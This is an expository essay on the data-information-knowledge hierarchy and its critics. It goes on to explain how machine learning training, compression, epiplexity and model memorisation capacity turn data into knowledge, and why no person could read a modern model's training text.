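# How machine learning turns data into knowledge, and why people may be unable to follow it

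## Data, information and knowledge

Machine learning is the part of computer science in which programs get their abilities from examples instead of from rules a programmer wrote. A spam filter learns from emails that people have marked as junk. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns from more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. An automatic procedure uses the examples to adjust a very large set of numbers, which then determine what the program does. The people who build the program choose the examples and write the procedure, but they don't write the numbers, and they can't learn much from looking at them about what the program has picked up.

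People often describe all this as turning data into knowledge. That description assumes that the numbers at the end amount to knowledge, and it leaves unclear who has that knowledge if no person can read them. Philosophers have argued about what knowledge is since Plato. Information scientists, who study how people record, organise and retrieve what they know, have argued for decades about how knowledge relates to data. Much of their argument concerns a picture of a ladder with data on the bottom rung and knowledge near the top. Anyone who talks of turning data into knowledge is probably relying on that picture.

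### Ackoff's ladder

*The Data-Information-Knowledge-Wisdom Hierarchy and its Antithesis* (Bernstein) credits the full hierarchy to Russell Ackoff, a management consultant and former professor at the Wharton School. Ackoff presented it in his 1988 presidential address to a society of systems researchers and published the address in 1989. *The Knowledge Pyramid* (Frické, 2019) goes through the hierarchy level by level.

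Ackoff defines data as symbols, produced by observation, that represent properties of objects, events and their surroundings. Frické gives the example of an unmanned weather station that records the highest and lowest temperature of each day. One entry might be "14 July, 26.1, 12.4". In Ackoff's view, the entry has no value until somebody uses it to answer a question.

Information answers a question, typically one that begins with "who", "what", "where", "when" or "how many". For example, someone who wants to know the average temperature for July can calculate it from the month's readings, reducing 62 numbers to one. Ackoff held that people infer information from data in this way, often by simple arithmetic or statistics. He also held that data and information differ in function, not structure. Digits stored in a file as data become information when they answer a question that someone has.

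Knowledge, the next level above information, is the know-how that lets people turn information into instructions and so control a system. Suppose a fruit grower compares several winters of readings from the weather station with the mornings when she found ice on her trees. She settles on a rule that if the sky is clear, the air is still and the temperature at sunset is below five degrees Celsius, she should expect frost before dawn and light the heaters.

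Ackoff put understanding above knowledge, but most later versions of the ladder unfortunately leave it out. Bernstein takes him to have meant the ability to assess and correct errors, though the word more commonly means a grasp of why something is so. A grower who understands frost knows that the ground loses its heat to the open sky on a clear night, and that cloud would send some of it back. She can therefore tell when her rule is about to fail, for instance when cloud arrives at midnight. Her neighbour may follow the same rule just as successfully for years without knowing why it works.

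Ackoff estimated that the human mind consists, on average, of about 40 percent data, 30 percent information, 20 percent knowledge, 10 percent understanding and virtually no wisdom, the top level of his hierarchy. Frické remarks that these numbers seem to have no basis.

### Two meanings of "information"

The middle rung carries a word with at least two quite different meanings, and machine learning uses both.

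Claude Shannon, an American mathematician and engineer, published the technical definition of information in 1948. He was working on how much a communication line can carry, and for that purpose the meaning of a message makes no difference. Shannon information measures how much uncertainty a message removes, which depends on how many other messages the sender might have sent and how likely each was. A message that had probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits, so the result of a fair coin toss carries one bit. Suppose a weather station sends one signal each morning, "frost" or "no frost", from a place where frost comes on one night in 32. The unlikely signal "frost" carries log₂ 32 = 5 bits, while the expected signal "no frost" carries about 0.05 bits. Over many nights the average is about 0.2 bits per signal.

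Shannon's measure ignores meaning. If the thermometer breaks and the station starts transmitting random digits, each digit becomes as hard to predict as possible. The broken station then produces more bits per digit than the working one did, but nobody can learn anything about the weather from them. The measure will matter for the question of how much a program extracts from its examples, but the ladder concerns semantic information, which has a meaning and may be true or false. Frické is right that Ackoff did not have Shannon's measure in mind.

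Semantic information is harder to measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* traces the first detailed theory to the philosophers Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap. Roughly, they proposed that a statement carries more information the more possibilities it rules out. For example, "There will be frost tonight" rules out a night without frost. "There will be frost or there won't" rules out nothing, so it carries no information, which seems right. But the theory also makes a contradiction such as "there will be frost and there won't" the most informative kind of statement, because it rules out every possibility.

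One solution is to require that information be true, which rules out contradictions. Floridi (2007) argued for this requirement under the name of the veridicality thesis. On his view, a false weather report isn't information at all. Many people find this usage strange, and philosophers haven't settled the matter. As recently as this spring, de Medeiros (2026) analyzed the theory and its commitments in *Floridi's Semantic Information Revisited*. Frické makes a similar demand of data. He holds that mistaken data are not data, just as counterfeit money is not money, because people use data to test theories and answer questions, and false entries are no good for either.

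This demand is awkward for machine learning. The text from which language models learn contains many false sentences, and it would be odd to say that these are not data, since they influence the result just as the true ones do. It seems better to define data and information without reference to truth and to require truth only of knowledge, since hardly anyone disputes that knowledge must be true. Data are then recorded symbols or measurements, before anyone or anything has drawn a conclusion from them. Information in the everyday sense is data that answer a question, rightly or wrongly.

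### Knowing that and knowing how

"Knowledge" is also ambiguous. It can mean knowing *that* a proposition is true, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, or it can mean an ability, such as knowing *how* to ride a bicycle. A proposition is something that a sentence can express and that is either true or false.

The classical analysis of knowing that goes back to Plato's dialogue *Theaetetus*. A person knows that *p* if and only if:

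- *p* is true;
- the person believes that *p*;
- the person has justification for believing that *p*.

If no frost comes, the grower didn't know that it would, however sure she felt. She also didn't know if frost comes but she never expected it. The justification condition excludes lucky guesses, such as a forecast she made by tossing a coin.

The three conditions are not quite enough. The American philosopher Edmund Gettier published counterexamples in 1963. In an example that follows his pattern, a thermometer has stuck at minus one. The grower has no reason to distrust it, and she happens to look at it on a night when the air is at minus one. Her belief is true and she has good grounds for it, yet most philosophers would deny that she knows the temperature, because she was right by luck. They disagree about what condition to add. For most purposes it is enough to require a true and well-founded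 grasp of how things are, where "well-founded" excludes this kind of luck.

Frické adds two variations on knowledge that matter once machines are involved. The first is public knowledge, which belongs to a community rather than an individual. A community knows a proposition if it is true and the community accepts it and has evidence for it, though no single member needs to hold all the evidence. The second is what the philosopher Alvin Goldman and others call weak knowledge, which is true belief without the justification. Frické suggests that information is weak knowledge that somebody has recorded. If so, information and knowledge are much closer together than Ackoff's ladder implies.

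Philosophers disagree about whether knowing how to do something consists of knowing facts. Intellectualists hold that it does. Chess fits their view, since someone who knows the rules knows how to play, though perhaps not how to win. These rules are facts, such as that bishops move diagonally and that a pawn may advance two squares on its first move. Riding a bicycle is harder for intellectualists to explain, because no rider can list the facts that keep her upright, and it is doubtful that her brain relies on such a list. They can reply that her knowledge of these facts is tacit, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi's term for knowledge that people have but can't put into words.

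The frost rule can take either form. The grower can write hers on a card and hand it to a stranger. An old farmhand may be just as good at predicting frost but go by the feel of the evening and have nothing to write down. The ladder doesn't show whether a trained program resembles the card, the farmhand, or neither.

### The case against the ladder

Critics have attacked both the ladder's words and its steps.

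Critics of the terms "data", "information" and "knowledge" usually begin with Zins (2007), which published 130 definitions of them written by 45 scholars for a study that ran from 2003 to 2005. People who write about the data-information-knowledge hierarchy often quote that number, but it is weaker evidence of disagreement than it seems, because 45 people who each define three words will produce about 135 definitions even if they agree on everything.

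The content of the definitions is better evidence, and *Knowledge Map of Information Science*, the study's own page, reproduces many of them. Shifra Baruchson-Arbib defines data as stimuli that people perceive through their senses, while Raya Fidel defines them as a string of symbols. H. M. Gladney places knowledge inside human brains and thinks that speech and writing can only hint at it. Michael Buckland also ties knowledge to what someone knows, but he accepts a looser use that covers whatever somebody has recorded and others could recover, even if no living person remembers it. No computer could contain knowledge under Gladney's definition, whereas Buckland's looser use would allow knowledge to exist in an archive that nobody has opened for a century.

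Still, confusion over words wouldn't sink the ladder by itself. Biologists disagree about what a species is and carry on with biology. The attack on the steps is more serious. Frické (2009), in *The knowledge pyramid*, called the ladder unsound and charged it with a central logical error, and his later encyclopedia article gives the reasoning. Put in terms of frost, it runs like this:

1. Data are singular. Each entry reports one thing at one place and time, such as last night's minimum.
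2. Joining singular reports together only makes longer reports of the same kind. Ten thousand clear, cold evenings that ended in frost are ten thousand evenings and no more.
3. Some information is general. "Clear, still evenings below five degrees end in frost" covers evenings that nobody measured, including all those that haven't happened yet.
4. No valid inference leads from "these" to "all". So there is information that nobody could have inferred from data alone, and Ackoff was wrong to think that information comes from data by inference.

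Frické's own example is "all rattlesnakes are dangerous". He points out that the statements an ordinary database can store amount to claims that something exists and has certain properties, joined by "and". That language has no word for "all", so it can't express the general claim, let alone prove it. He adds that some information concerns things no one observes directly. Physicists know the mass of the electron to many decimal places, but on Ackoff's definition that figure could never have been a datum.

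David Hume made much the same logical point in the eighteenth century. "Valid" here means that the conclusion can't be false if the premises are true, and hardly any reasoning about the world meets that standard. Frické agrees that all knowledge is fallible, readings included. So the argument shows that people need something besides data to learn general truths, not that they can't learn them. The grower's records fit "frost follows below five degrees", but they fit "frost follows below five degrees until 2030 and never afterwards" equally well. The readings give her no reason to reject the second rule. She does so without a thought because she assumes that nature doesn't work that way. Any procedure that draws general rules from examples, whether a grower's or a computer's, has to rely on assumptions of this kind.

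Frické's other argument against the ladder is that data already contain knowledge. A thermometer that reads "minus one degree" is registering the length of a column of liquid or the resistance of a wire, and somebody needed a theory of how liquids expand or how metals conduct to mark the scale. Theory also decides what people measure. Someone chose to record air temperature twice a day rather than the colour of passing cars. Frické cites Ilkka Tuomi, who concluded in 1999 that the ladder is upside down and that people need knowledge before they can have data. Rafael Capurro, another of the scholars whom Zins questioned, called the progression from data to knowledge "a fairytale".

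Gordana Dodig-Crnkovic, also on Zins's panel, agreed that theory shapes all data but argued that little follows from this. People use theory-laden data to refute theories all the time. The grower trusts her thermometer because of one body of theory, but its readings can still prove her frost rule wrong. This seems correct, and it limits Tuomi's argument, because data shaped by knowledge can still contradict what people believe.

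Frické also warns that people who believe data turns into knowledge by itself will hoard data in the hope that it will one day be useful. He repeats Karl Popper's story of a man who spent his life writing down everything he observed and left the notes to the Royal Society, where they were of no use to anyone. Frické thinks a sensible investigator starts with a question and collects the data relevant to it.

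This part of Frické's case is now less convincing than the logic. Developers of language models gathered enormous quantities of text written for other purposes, and the resulting programs can answer questions that nobody had in mind when the text was collected. Perhaps the notes of Popper's man would also have been useful with a machine to read them. But the comparison isn't quite fair to Frické, because the text, unlike a list of random observations, already contained people's questions, theories and conclusions.

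### What is left of it

The ladder's defenders mostly treat it as a practical guide and don't claim that it is true. Bernstein points out that Ackoff was a management theorist who wanted to help people run organisations and said little about how anyone discovers anything. The ladder helps librarians and students think about how records might become something usable, and people can also follow it downward, from a piece of advice to the records behind it. Bernstein concedes that it would be wrong to read the ladder as an accurate account of how knowledge develops. He wants a reappraisal, though not necessarily the removal from the field that Frické recommends.

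Baker, Chakraborty and McAdams (2025), in *Revisiting the Information Hierarchy in the AI Era*, object that the usual pyramid leaves out misinformation and ignorance, and propose a version that includes them. Eduardo (2026), in *From Data to Wisdom*, keeps Ackoff's categories but not their fixed order. He treats them as different jobs within an inquiry, such as observing, interpreting, modelling and checking. An inquiry can start with any of them, and they can feed back into one another. A surprising reading may prompt a new theory, which may then lead someone to take new readings. Eduardo also warns that a prediction doesn't count as well-founded knowledge just because a model produced it.

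Eduardo's approach keeps about as much of the ladder as the objections allow. The ladder rightly distinguishes a reading, an answer to a question, a rule that someone has reason to trust, and a grasp of why the rule holds. A person or a machine can have one of these without the next. But the ladder is wrong to suggest that each turns into the next automatically, with nothing added.

### Some words from machine learning

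In machine learning a *model* is a mathematical function, with adjustable numbers in it, that turns an input into an output. A very small one could forecast the night's lowest temperature *M* from the temperature at sunset *S*:

*M* = *a* × *S* + *b*

The adjustable numbers, here *a* and *b*, are the model's *parameters*. In larger models people often call them weights.

The *loss* is a single number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are on a set of examples. For the frost model, it could be the square of the difference between the forecast and recorded minimum temperatures, averaged over all recorded nights. If the model forecast minus one and the thermometer recorded plus one, the squared difference for that night is four.

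*Training* automatically adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss. Suppose that training on clear, still nights ends with *a* = 1 and *b* = −5. The forecast is then below freezing exactly when the temperature at sunset is below five degrees. This is the same as the grower's rule, but it came from training and nobody entered it by hand. Anyone can read the rule from the parameters because there are only two.

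A *neural network* is a model made of many simple units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the results and applies a simple fixed function to the sum, for example one that replaces negative numbers with zero. It then passes the output to units in the next layer. One unit can do very little, but large networks can approximate very complicated relationships between input and output. The biggest language models are neural networks with hundreds of billions of parameters or more.

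A language model processes text as *tokens*, chunks that average about three quarters of an English word. A common word is often a single token, while a rare one may take several. During its main training, the model has to predict the next token in a text, and its loss is high when it gives a low probability to the token that actually comes next.

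## How training turns data into a model

Before machine learning became the usual method, programmers who wanted a computer to do an expert's job had to interview the expert. In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, Feigenbaum (1977) describes PUFF, a program from his group at Stanford University that diagnosed lung disease from breathing tests. Engineers extracted its 55 "if … then …" rules from a single lung specialist with the help of a hundred carefully chosen cases. Under one rule, a patient probably has emphysema if the airways are obstructed, gas passes poorly from the lungs into the blood, the lungs hold more air than they should, and too much of it stays behind after breathing out. On 150 new cases, PUFF agreed with the specialist roughly 90 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the disease and on how close a match counted as agreement.

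No textbook contained these rules. In Feigenbaum's experience, much of what experts know stays private because they can't state it, even when they are willing to. An outsider can often draw out this knowledge by showing the expert case after case. With PUFF this was quick, taking fewer than 50 hours of the specialist's time and 20 weeks of engineers' work, but someone had to start again for every new subject. Feigenbaum called acquiring knowledge "the bottleneck problem", and people in the field came to call it the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

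The method's one great advantage was that people could read the result. MYCIN, a related program for blood infections and meningitis, let a doctor ask why it had requested a piece of information or how it had reached a conclusion, and it displayed the rules it had used. Feigenbaum was sure that no doctor would have accepted the program otherwise.

His group also tried to get around the bottleneck by having a program find the rules itself. META-DENDRAL was given measurements of how known molecules break apart in a mass spectrometer, an instrument that chemists use to identify substances. It generated candidate rules, beginning with very general ones and making them more specific, and kept those that the measurements supported. For some families of molecules whose behaviour chemists hadn't yet worked out, it found rules that experts judged excellent, and a chemistry journal published them.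 Chemists could read the rules because people had decided beforehand what form a rule could take.

### Knowledge discovery in databases

By the 1990s many organisations had the opposite problem, with far more data than their experts could look at. In *From Data Mining to Knowledge Discovery in Databases*, Fayyad, Piatetsky-Shapiro and Smyth (1996) mention astronomy databases of a billion records and ask who could be expected to digest even millions. They wanted computers to do part of the work. They defined knowledge discovery in databases as the nontrivial process of finding patterns in data that are valid, novel, potentially useful and ultimately understandable.

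Their process has nine steps, and only the seventh is the automatic search for patterns, which they call data mining. In the first six, people learn about the subject and settle on a goal, select the data, clean them, decide which features matter, choose a type of method, and choose a particular algorithm. In the last two, people interpret the patterns and act on them, often going back to an earlier step. Fayyad and his co-authors thought the other eight steps mattered at least as much as the search. A computer that searches long enough will find impressive patterns even in random numbers, and people have to discard them.

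They counted a pattern as knowledge if it passed a threshold of interest set by the user, and they said plainly that this wasn't a philosophical definition. Their requirement that patterns be understandable already caused them trouble. In their example of a bank deciding on loans, a neural network could separate good borrowers from bad ones with a complicated curve, while a simpler method drew a single line at some level of income. The curve might well be more accurate, but only the line gave the bank a rule that an employee could read.

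Developers of language models have largely given up on readable patterns. They still choose and filter the data, design the network and decide what the loss should measure. But nobody approves each pattern the model learns, and training doesn't require anyone to be able to describe them.

### One step of training

The frost model from the previous section, *M* = *a* × *S* + *b*, is small enough to train by hand. Suppose its parameters are currently *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0. One evening the temperature at sunset is four degrees, and the thermometer later records a minimum of minus one.

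1. **Predict.** The model forecasts 0.5 × 4 + 0 = 2 degrees.
2. **Measure the loss.** The forecast is three degrees too high, so the squared error is 9.
3. **Find out which way to move each parameter.** Calculus shows how steeply the loss rises as each parameter rises. The slope is 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 for *a* and 2 × 3 = 6 for *b*. Both are positive, so both parameters should come down, and *a* should move more.
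4. **Adjust.** The procedure subtracts a small fraction of the slope, here one hundredth, from each parameter. This gives *a* = 0.26 and *b* = −0.06.

With these parameters the model would have forecast 0.98 degrees, and the loss would have been about 3.9. The result depends on what fraction of each slope the procedure subtracts. If it had subtracted a tenth, the forecast would have overshot to −8.2 degrees and the loss would have risen to about 52.

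Many pairs of *a* and *b* give the right answer for this one night, so the procedure repeats the four steps with other nights, which change the parameters in somewhat different ways. It stops when further steps no longer reduce the average loss. This procedure is called *gradient descent*, and nearly all neural networks learn by some version of it.

Training a large network requires calculating the slope for billions of parameters, most of which affect the output only through many later layers. An algorithm called *backpropagation* starts from the error at the output and works backwards one layer at a time, calculating how much each parameter contributed to the error. It calculates all the slopes in one pass, which takes about twice as much computation as making the prediction.

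For a language model, the loss on a token is log₂(1/*p*) bits, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. (Programmers usually use a different logarithm, which only changes the unit.) If the text reads "The frost killed the tomatoes" and the model gave "tomatoes" a probability of one in 32, the loss is five bits. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to raise that probability slightly. This also changes its predictions for many other sentences, because it uses the same parameters for all of them. After training on enough sentences about frost and gardens, the model will get better at predicting ones that were never in its data.

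Training involves an enormous amount of repetition. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, give the example of a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, its training took about 7 × 10²³ operations. A computer could record them all, but no one could tell from the record why the parameters ended up with the values they did.

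### Learning as compression

A model that predicts well can also compress data. If it gives the next token a probability *p*, a suitable code can store that token in about log₂(1/*p*) bits, so likely tokens take little space. The total loss on a text is therefore close to the length of the compressed text, provided that whoever decompresses it has the same model.

But the recipient has to get the model from somewhere. A fair count of the bits includes the model as well as the data, and the *minimum description length* principle recommends the model that makes this total as small as possible:

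*L*(*x*) = min over *H* of [*L*(*H*) − log₂ *P*(*x* | *H*)]

Here *x* is the data and *H* is a candidate model, or hypothesis. *L*(*H*) is the number of bits needed to write down the hypothesis, and −log₂ *P*(*x* | *H*) is the number needed to write down the data for someone who already has the hypothesis. People call this a two-part code because the message consists of a hypothesis followed by the data.

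Suppose someone flips a coin 1,000 times and gets 900 heads. Writing 1 for heads and 0 for tails takes 1,000 bits. If the recipient already knows that the coin lands heads 90 percent of the time, the sender can use fewer. Each head then takes log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.15 bits, and each tail takes log₂(1/0.1), or about 3.3 bits, for a total of 469 bits. Telling the recipient the bias takes about five more bits, enough to pick one of 32 evenly spaced values. The nearest value is 90.6 percent, and using it instead of 90 percent adds only a third of a bit.

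| Hypothesis | Bits to state it | Bits for the flips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coin is fair | about 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| The coin lands heads 90% of the time | about 5 | 469 | 474 |
| The flips came out exactly as follows: … | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

The hypothesis that lists every flip fits the data perfectly but doesn't shorten the description. It contains no pattern, so it's useless for predicting the next flip. The hypothesis of a fair coin is short but leaves out the pattern in the data. A short description of the data needs a hypothesis between these two, one that states the pattern without listing every flip.

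A longer record justifies a more elaborate hypothesis. With only ten flips, nine of them heads, the biased-coin hypothesis would need about 4.7 bits for the flips and five for the bias, barely less than the ten bits of the plain record.

The principle also gives the grower a reason to reject the rule that frost follows readings below five degrees only until 2030. Stating the date takes extra bits without shortening the description of her readings. This doesn't refute Hume, because nothing guarantees that nature follows rules with short descriptions, and which description is shorter depends partly on the language. If a language had a single word for "frost until 2030", the odd rule would be short. Translating between general-purpose programming languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, which matters less as the data grow, but the principle still requires some assumption about simplicity.

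### The puzzle of AlphaZero

Compression explains how a model can extract a pattern that is already in its data. It doesn't obviously explain AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero started with the rules and a learning algorithm, both of which are short, and used no human games. After training, it played better than any person, and its parameters took up megabytes.

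A theorem in Shannon's theory, the *data processing inequality*, seems to rule this out. The result of a calculation on data can't contain more information about a thing than the data did. The average of the grower's July readings, for example, can't contain more information about July's weather than the readings themselves. Similarly, the output of a fixed calculation can't have higher entropy, or average Shannon information, than its input.

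The other standard theory measures the information in a string of symbols by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that prints the string. AlphaZero's parameters look complicated, but a short program could print them by running the learning algorithm on the rules of chess for a set number of steps. The random choices in training don't change this, since ordinary computers produce them with short deterministic programs. On either theory, AlphaZero learned practically nothing. Yet human players have learned ideas from it, so something must be wrong with applying these measures here.

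### Information for an observer with limited time

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to the assumption that whoever receives the information has unlimited computing power. For such an observer, the rules contain everything there is to know about chess, because it could play through every possible game and pick the best move in any position, which no person or machine can do.

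They take the two-part code and add a time limit, *T*. Only programs that can calculate the probability of the data within *T* steps, and generate similar data in the same time, may serve as hypotheses. Among these, let *P*\* be the program with the shortest total description:

*P*\* = the program *P* that minimises |*P*| + E[log₂ 1/*P*(*X*)]

Here *X* is the source of the data, |*P*| is the length of the program in bits, and E stands for the average over the data that the source might produce. The two parts of the total then get names of their own:

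- The *epiplexity* of the data is |*P*\*|, the length of the best program. It measures structure.
- The *time-bounded entropy* is E[log₂ 1/*P*\*(*X*)], the bits that the data still cost once the observer has the best program. It measures what remains unpredictable.

The biased coin has about 469 bits of time-bounded entropy and only about five bits of epiplexity, apart from a small fixed overhead. The weather station with the broken thermometer has more bits per digit than the working station under both Shannon's measure and time-bounded entropy. But its epiplexity is close to zero, which fits the fact that nobody can learn anything from its readings.

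Both quantities depend on how much the observer can compute. A pseudorandom generator is a short program that stretches a small random seed into a long stream of bits that no fast procedure can distinguish from coin flips. Suppose the seed has 256 bits and the stream has a million. An observer with unlimited time needs only the 256 bits to recreate the whole stream. Finzi and colleagues prove that for an observer with a realistic time limit, the stream has nearly the maximum possible entropy and almost no epiplexity. The proof assumes that such generators exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. If they do exist, a fixed calculation can create information for a limited observer, though in this case only the random kind.

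AlphaZero's training created structural information. The short program that searches every line of play exceeds any realistic time limit, so it can't be *P*\*. *P*\* must instead judge positions quickly, and to do this well it has to store many patterns that the exhaustive search would work out afresh each time. Shannon's theorem still holds for the quantity he defined. One could also say that AlphaZero stored the results of a long calculation, without calling them information. But it would be strange to say that a student who works through a geometry textbook learned nothing just because everything in it follows from the axioms.

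### Measuring epiplexity

Nobody can search through all possible programs for the best one, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks as stand-ins. They measure a network's structure by how much information it absorbed during training, which they estimate from its *loss curve*, the record of how the loss fell. Counting the bits in the network's parameter file would overstate its structure, particularly for a large network that has seen little data.

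The simpler of their two methods adds up the loss on each new piece of data just before the network trains on it, then subtracts the finished network's total loss on the same data. The resulting estimate is the area under the loss curve and above its final level. If the losses on six successive pieces are 10, 6, 4, 3, 3 and 3 bits, the final level is 3 and the estimate is 7 + 3 + 1 = 11 bits. The estimate is zero for random data, because the loss never falls, and small for very simple data, because the loss falls almost at once. It is large only when the loss keeps falling for a long time.

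This method rests partly on a heuristic argument. A more rigorous method trains a second network on text generated by the first and counts the bits needed to steer the second network, but this usually takes two to ten times as long. The simpler method tends to give figures several times larger. The two methods mostly agree on which data have more structure, though this isn't guaranteed.

For a clean test, Finzi and colleagues used *cellular automata*. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each either on or off. A rule determines each cell's next state from only its current state and those of its two neighbours, and there are 256 possible rules. The team applied a rule 48 times to a random row of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the final row from the first.

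With rule 15, the loss quickly dropped to its minimum because the pattern repeats. The models couldn't predict rule 30's rows at all, so its output had high entropy but no epiplexity. With rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly throughout training, and the estimated epiplexity was high. The three programs are almost the same length and take equally long to run, so neither a program's length nor its running time determines how much there is to learn from its output.

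In a further experiment with rule 54, networks eventually learned less structure when given more computing power, but only if they could write out the intermediate rows. Networks that had to predict the final row directly kept learning more structure, probably the shapes that drift across the grid and what happens when they collide. Past a certain amount of computing power, the networks that could write out the intermediate rows suddenly did better with a much shorter description, apparently because they had learned the rule itself and applied it repeatedly. Knowledge of the shapes had been a substitute for computing power. Finzi and colleagues expect such a drop in structure to be rare with natural data, where no practical amount of computing reveals a simple underlying rule.

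A network can also learn a method that the process generating its data never used. For example, a reader who wants to predict the murderer in a mystery novel has to solve the mystery from the clues, even though the author chose the murderer first and never had to solve it. In one mathematical experiment, researchers generated sequences from a random table of probabilities and showed a network only part of the table. The network learned to use the visible part and to estimate the rest from the sequence so far. The program that generated the sequences had the full table, so it did no estimating. So a model trained on human writing isn't necessarily limited to the methods of the people who wrote it, but the experiment used only eight symbols and can't show how far this goes.

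The results with real data are less clean but more relevant. The team recorded chess games in two orders, either the moves and then the final position, or the final position and then the moves. Working out the moves from the final position is harder, and the second order gave both higher entropy and higher epiplexity. After further training, networks that had learned from the second order were about as good as the others at chess puzzles but noticeably better at judging which side was ahead. Among the kinds of data the team compared, English web text had the most epiplexity, then chess games, then small images. Structure made up only a tiny fraction of the information in all three. In the images, over 99 percent of the information was random, mostly exact pixel values.

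This may help explain why training on text produces such widely useful models, but epiplexity measures only how much structure a model can learn from data. Finzi and colleagues stress that much of that structure can be irrelevant to a given task. Text can also be highly structured and false. A network that absorbed a library of astrology would gain many bits of epiplexity, even though astrology's claims about how the planets affect people's careers are untrue.

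### How much a model can hold

Other researchers have measured how much a network can store per parameter. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) invented people, gave each one a random birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer, and wrote these details up as short English biographies. Because they chose the details at random from lists of known length, they could calculate how many bits of information each biography contained. A birthplace drawn from 200 cities, for example, adds log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. The city where a person works adds none, because the employer determines it. The five random details come to about 47 bits per person.

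They trained networks of many sizes on these biographies and calculated how many bits of fact each had stored. The networks stored about two bits per parameter, almost regardless of their size and shape, but only when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training. At 100 appearances, capacity fell to one bit per parameter. Storing each parameter in eight bits did not reduce capacity, but storing it in four bits cut capacity to 0.7 bits of fact per parameter.

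Junk text did more damage. When there were seven tokens of junk for each useful one and each fact appeared 100 times, the networks stored a twentieth as much as they did without junk. They stored half as much when every useful passage began with the same marker, much as a web address might identify an encyclopedia, even though nothing in the training explained what the marker meant.

Morris and colleagues trained small networks, with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters, on random strings that contained no facts or patterns. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so each string carries 704 bits. If a trained network can encode a string in 100 bits, it must have stored the other 604. As the researchers added strings, the total number of bits stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 per parameter. Doubling the precision of each parameter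 from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the additional bits did not store data.

The two figures differ mainly because they measure different things. Morris and colleagues count every bit that training saves in describing a string. Allen-Zhu and Li count only the facts, though their networks also had to learn English sentences and connect each name to its details however the biography was phrased. Allen-Zhu and Li report that, with some further training, such networks can answer questions about the facts, which is more than reciting a string. The networks, repetition counts and estimation methods also differed, and no one has fully separated these effects.

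Later figures cast doubt on there being a single constant. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, applied the method of Morris and colleagues to small networks that had to memorise random answers to short questions, and got only about 0.785 bits per parameter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured 2.00 bits per parameter for adapters, small sets of extra parameters that people add to a finished model, on one model with 1.5 billion parameters. That is a lower limit, since training was short and the measure ignored strings that the adapter had only partly learned. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) instead examines how wide a network must be to memorise a given number of items perfectly. Over the range it tested, the necessary width grew only with the logarithm of that number.

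Such figures give only a rough idea of how large a model would have to be to hold everything people have written down, and two estimates for smaller bodies of knowledge differ by a factor of more than 100. Allen-Zhu and Li calculate that 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which they think is more than all the knowledge in the English Wikipedia and English textbooks. Their calculation assumes ideal training and relies on their guess that 20.5 billion words contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, or about two thirds of a bit per word. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising all the facts in Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

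Capacity also seems to affect whether a network memorises or generalises. When Morris and colleagues replaced the random strings with real text, networks memorised individual passages until they reached capacity. Given more text than they could hold, they stored less about each passage and got better at predicting passages they had never seen. Perhaps they had to share storage between passages, and patterns common to many passages take the least capacity to share.

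That can't be the whole explanation, though. Song and Ye trained networks on division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. Some small networks learned to divide correctly straight away, even though they had room to memorise every example. Larger networks memorised first and learned to divide later. Song and Ye think that training tends to reach whichever solution takes less time to learn, and larger networks memorise faster. Their measurements of the two learning times roughly predicted the size at which networks began memorising first.

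Large language models have very little room to store their training data. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the Llama model with 8 billion parameters could store about 29 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. That is about one five-hundredth of a bit for each of the 15 trillion tokens in its training text. Even if the true capacity were several times larger, the model could store only a tiny fraction of that text word for word. It may well hold passages that appeared hundreds of times, but it must have discarded nearly all the rest or reduced it to patterns that many texts share.

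## Why people cannot inspect the data

A model's parameters are a poor record of its training text. The text itself is mostly in ordinary language, and anyone who has a copy can open a document and read it, but there are too many documents for a person to read them all.

### How long the reading would take

Trinity Large is a language model from the American company Arcee AI. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes its data in unusual detail. The data company DatologyAI put together 20 trillion tokens, and the model trained on 17 trillion of them, which is 12.75 trillion words at three quarters of a word per token.

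Adults read English non-fiction at about 238 words a minute, according to earlier research cited in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026). At that speed, someone who read for eight hours every day would read 41.7 million words a year.

12.75 trillion words ÷ 41.7 million words a year ≈ 306,000 years

That is about as long as the human species has existed. This calculation is rough, because the collection also contains computer code and text in 14 languages besides English, but being off by a factor of two or three would hardly matter. *Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers* (2019) estimates that a person who read two books a week from age 8 to 78 would finish 7,280 books. If each book has 90,000 words, Trinity Large trained on as much text as 19,000 such people would read in their lives.

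A company could hire about 306,000 people to finish the reading in a year, for about 13 billion dollars in wages at 15 dollars an hour. But each reader would know only her own share of the data. If a false claim about a medicine appeared in 5,000 documents, 5,000 different people might each see it once and not think it important. Somebody would have to combine their reports, and reading just one page of notes from each reader would take that person nearly four years.

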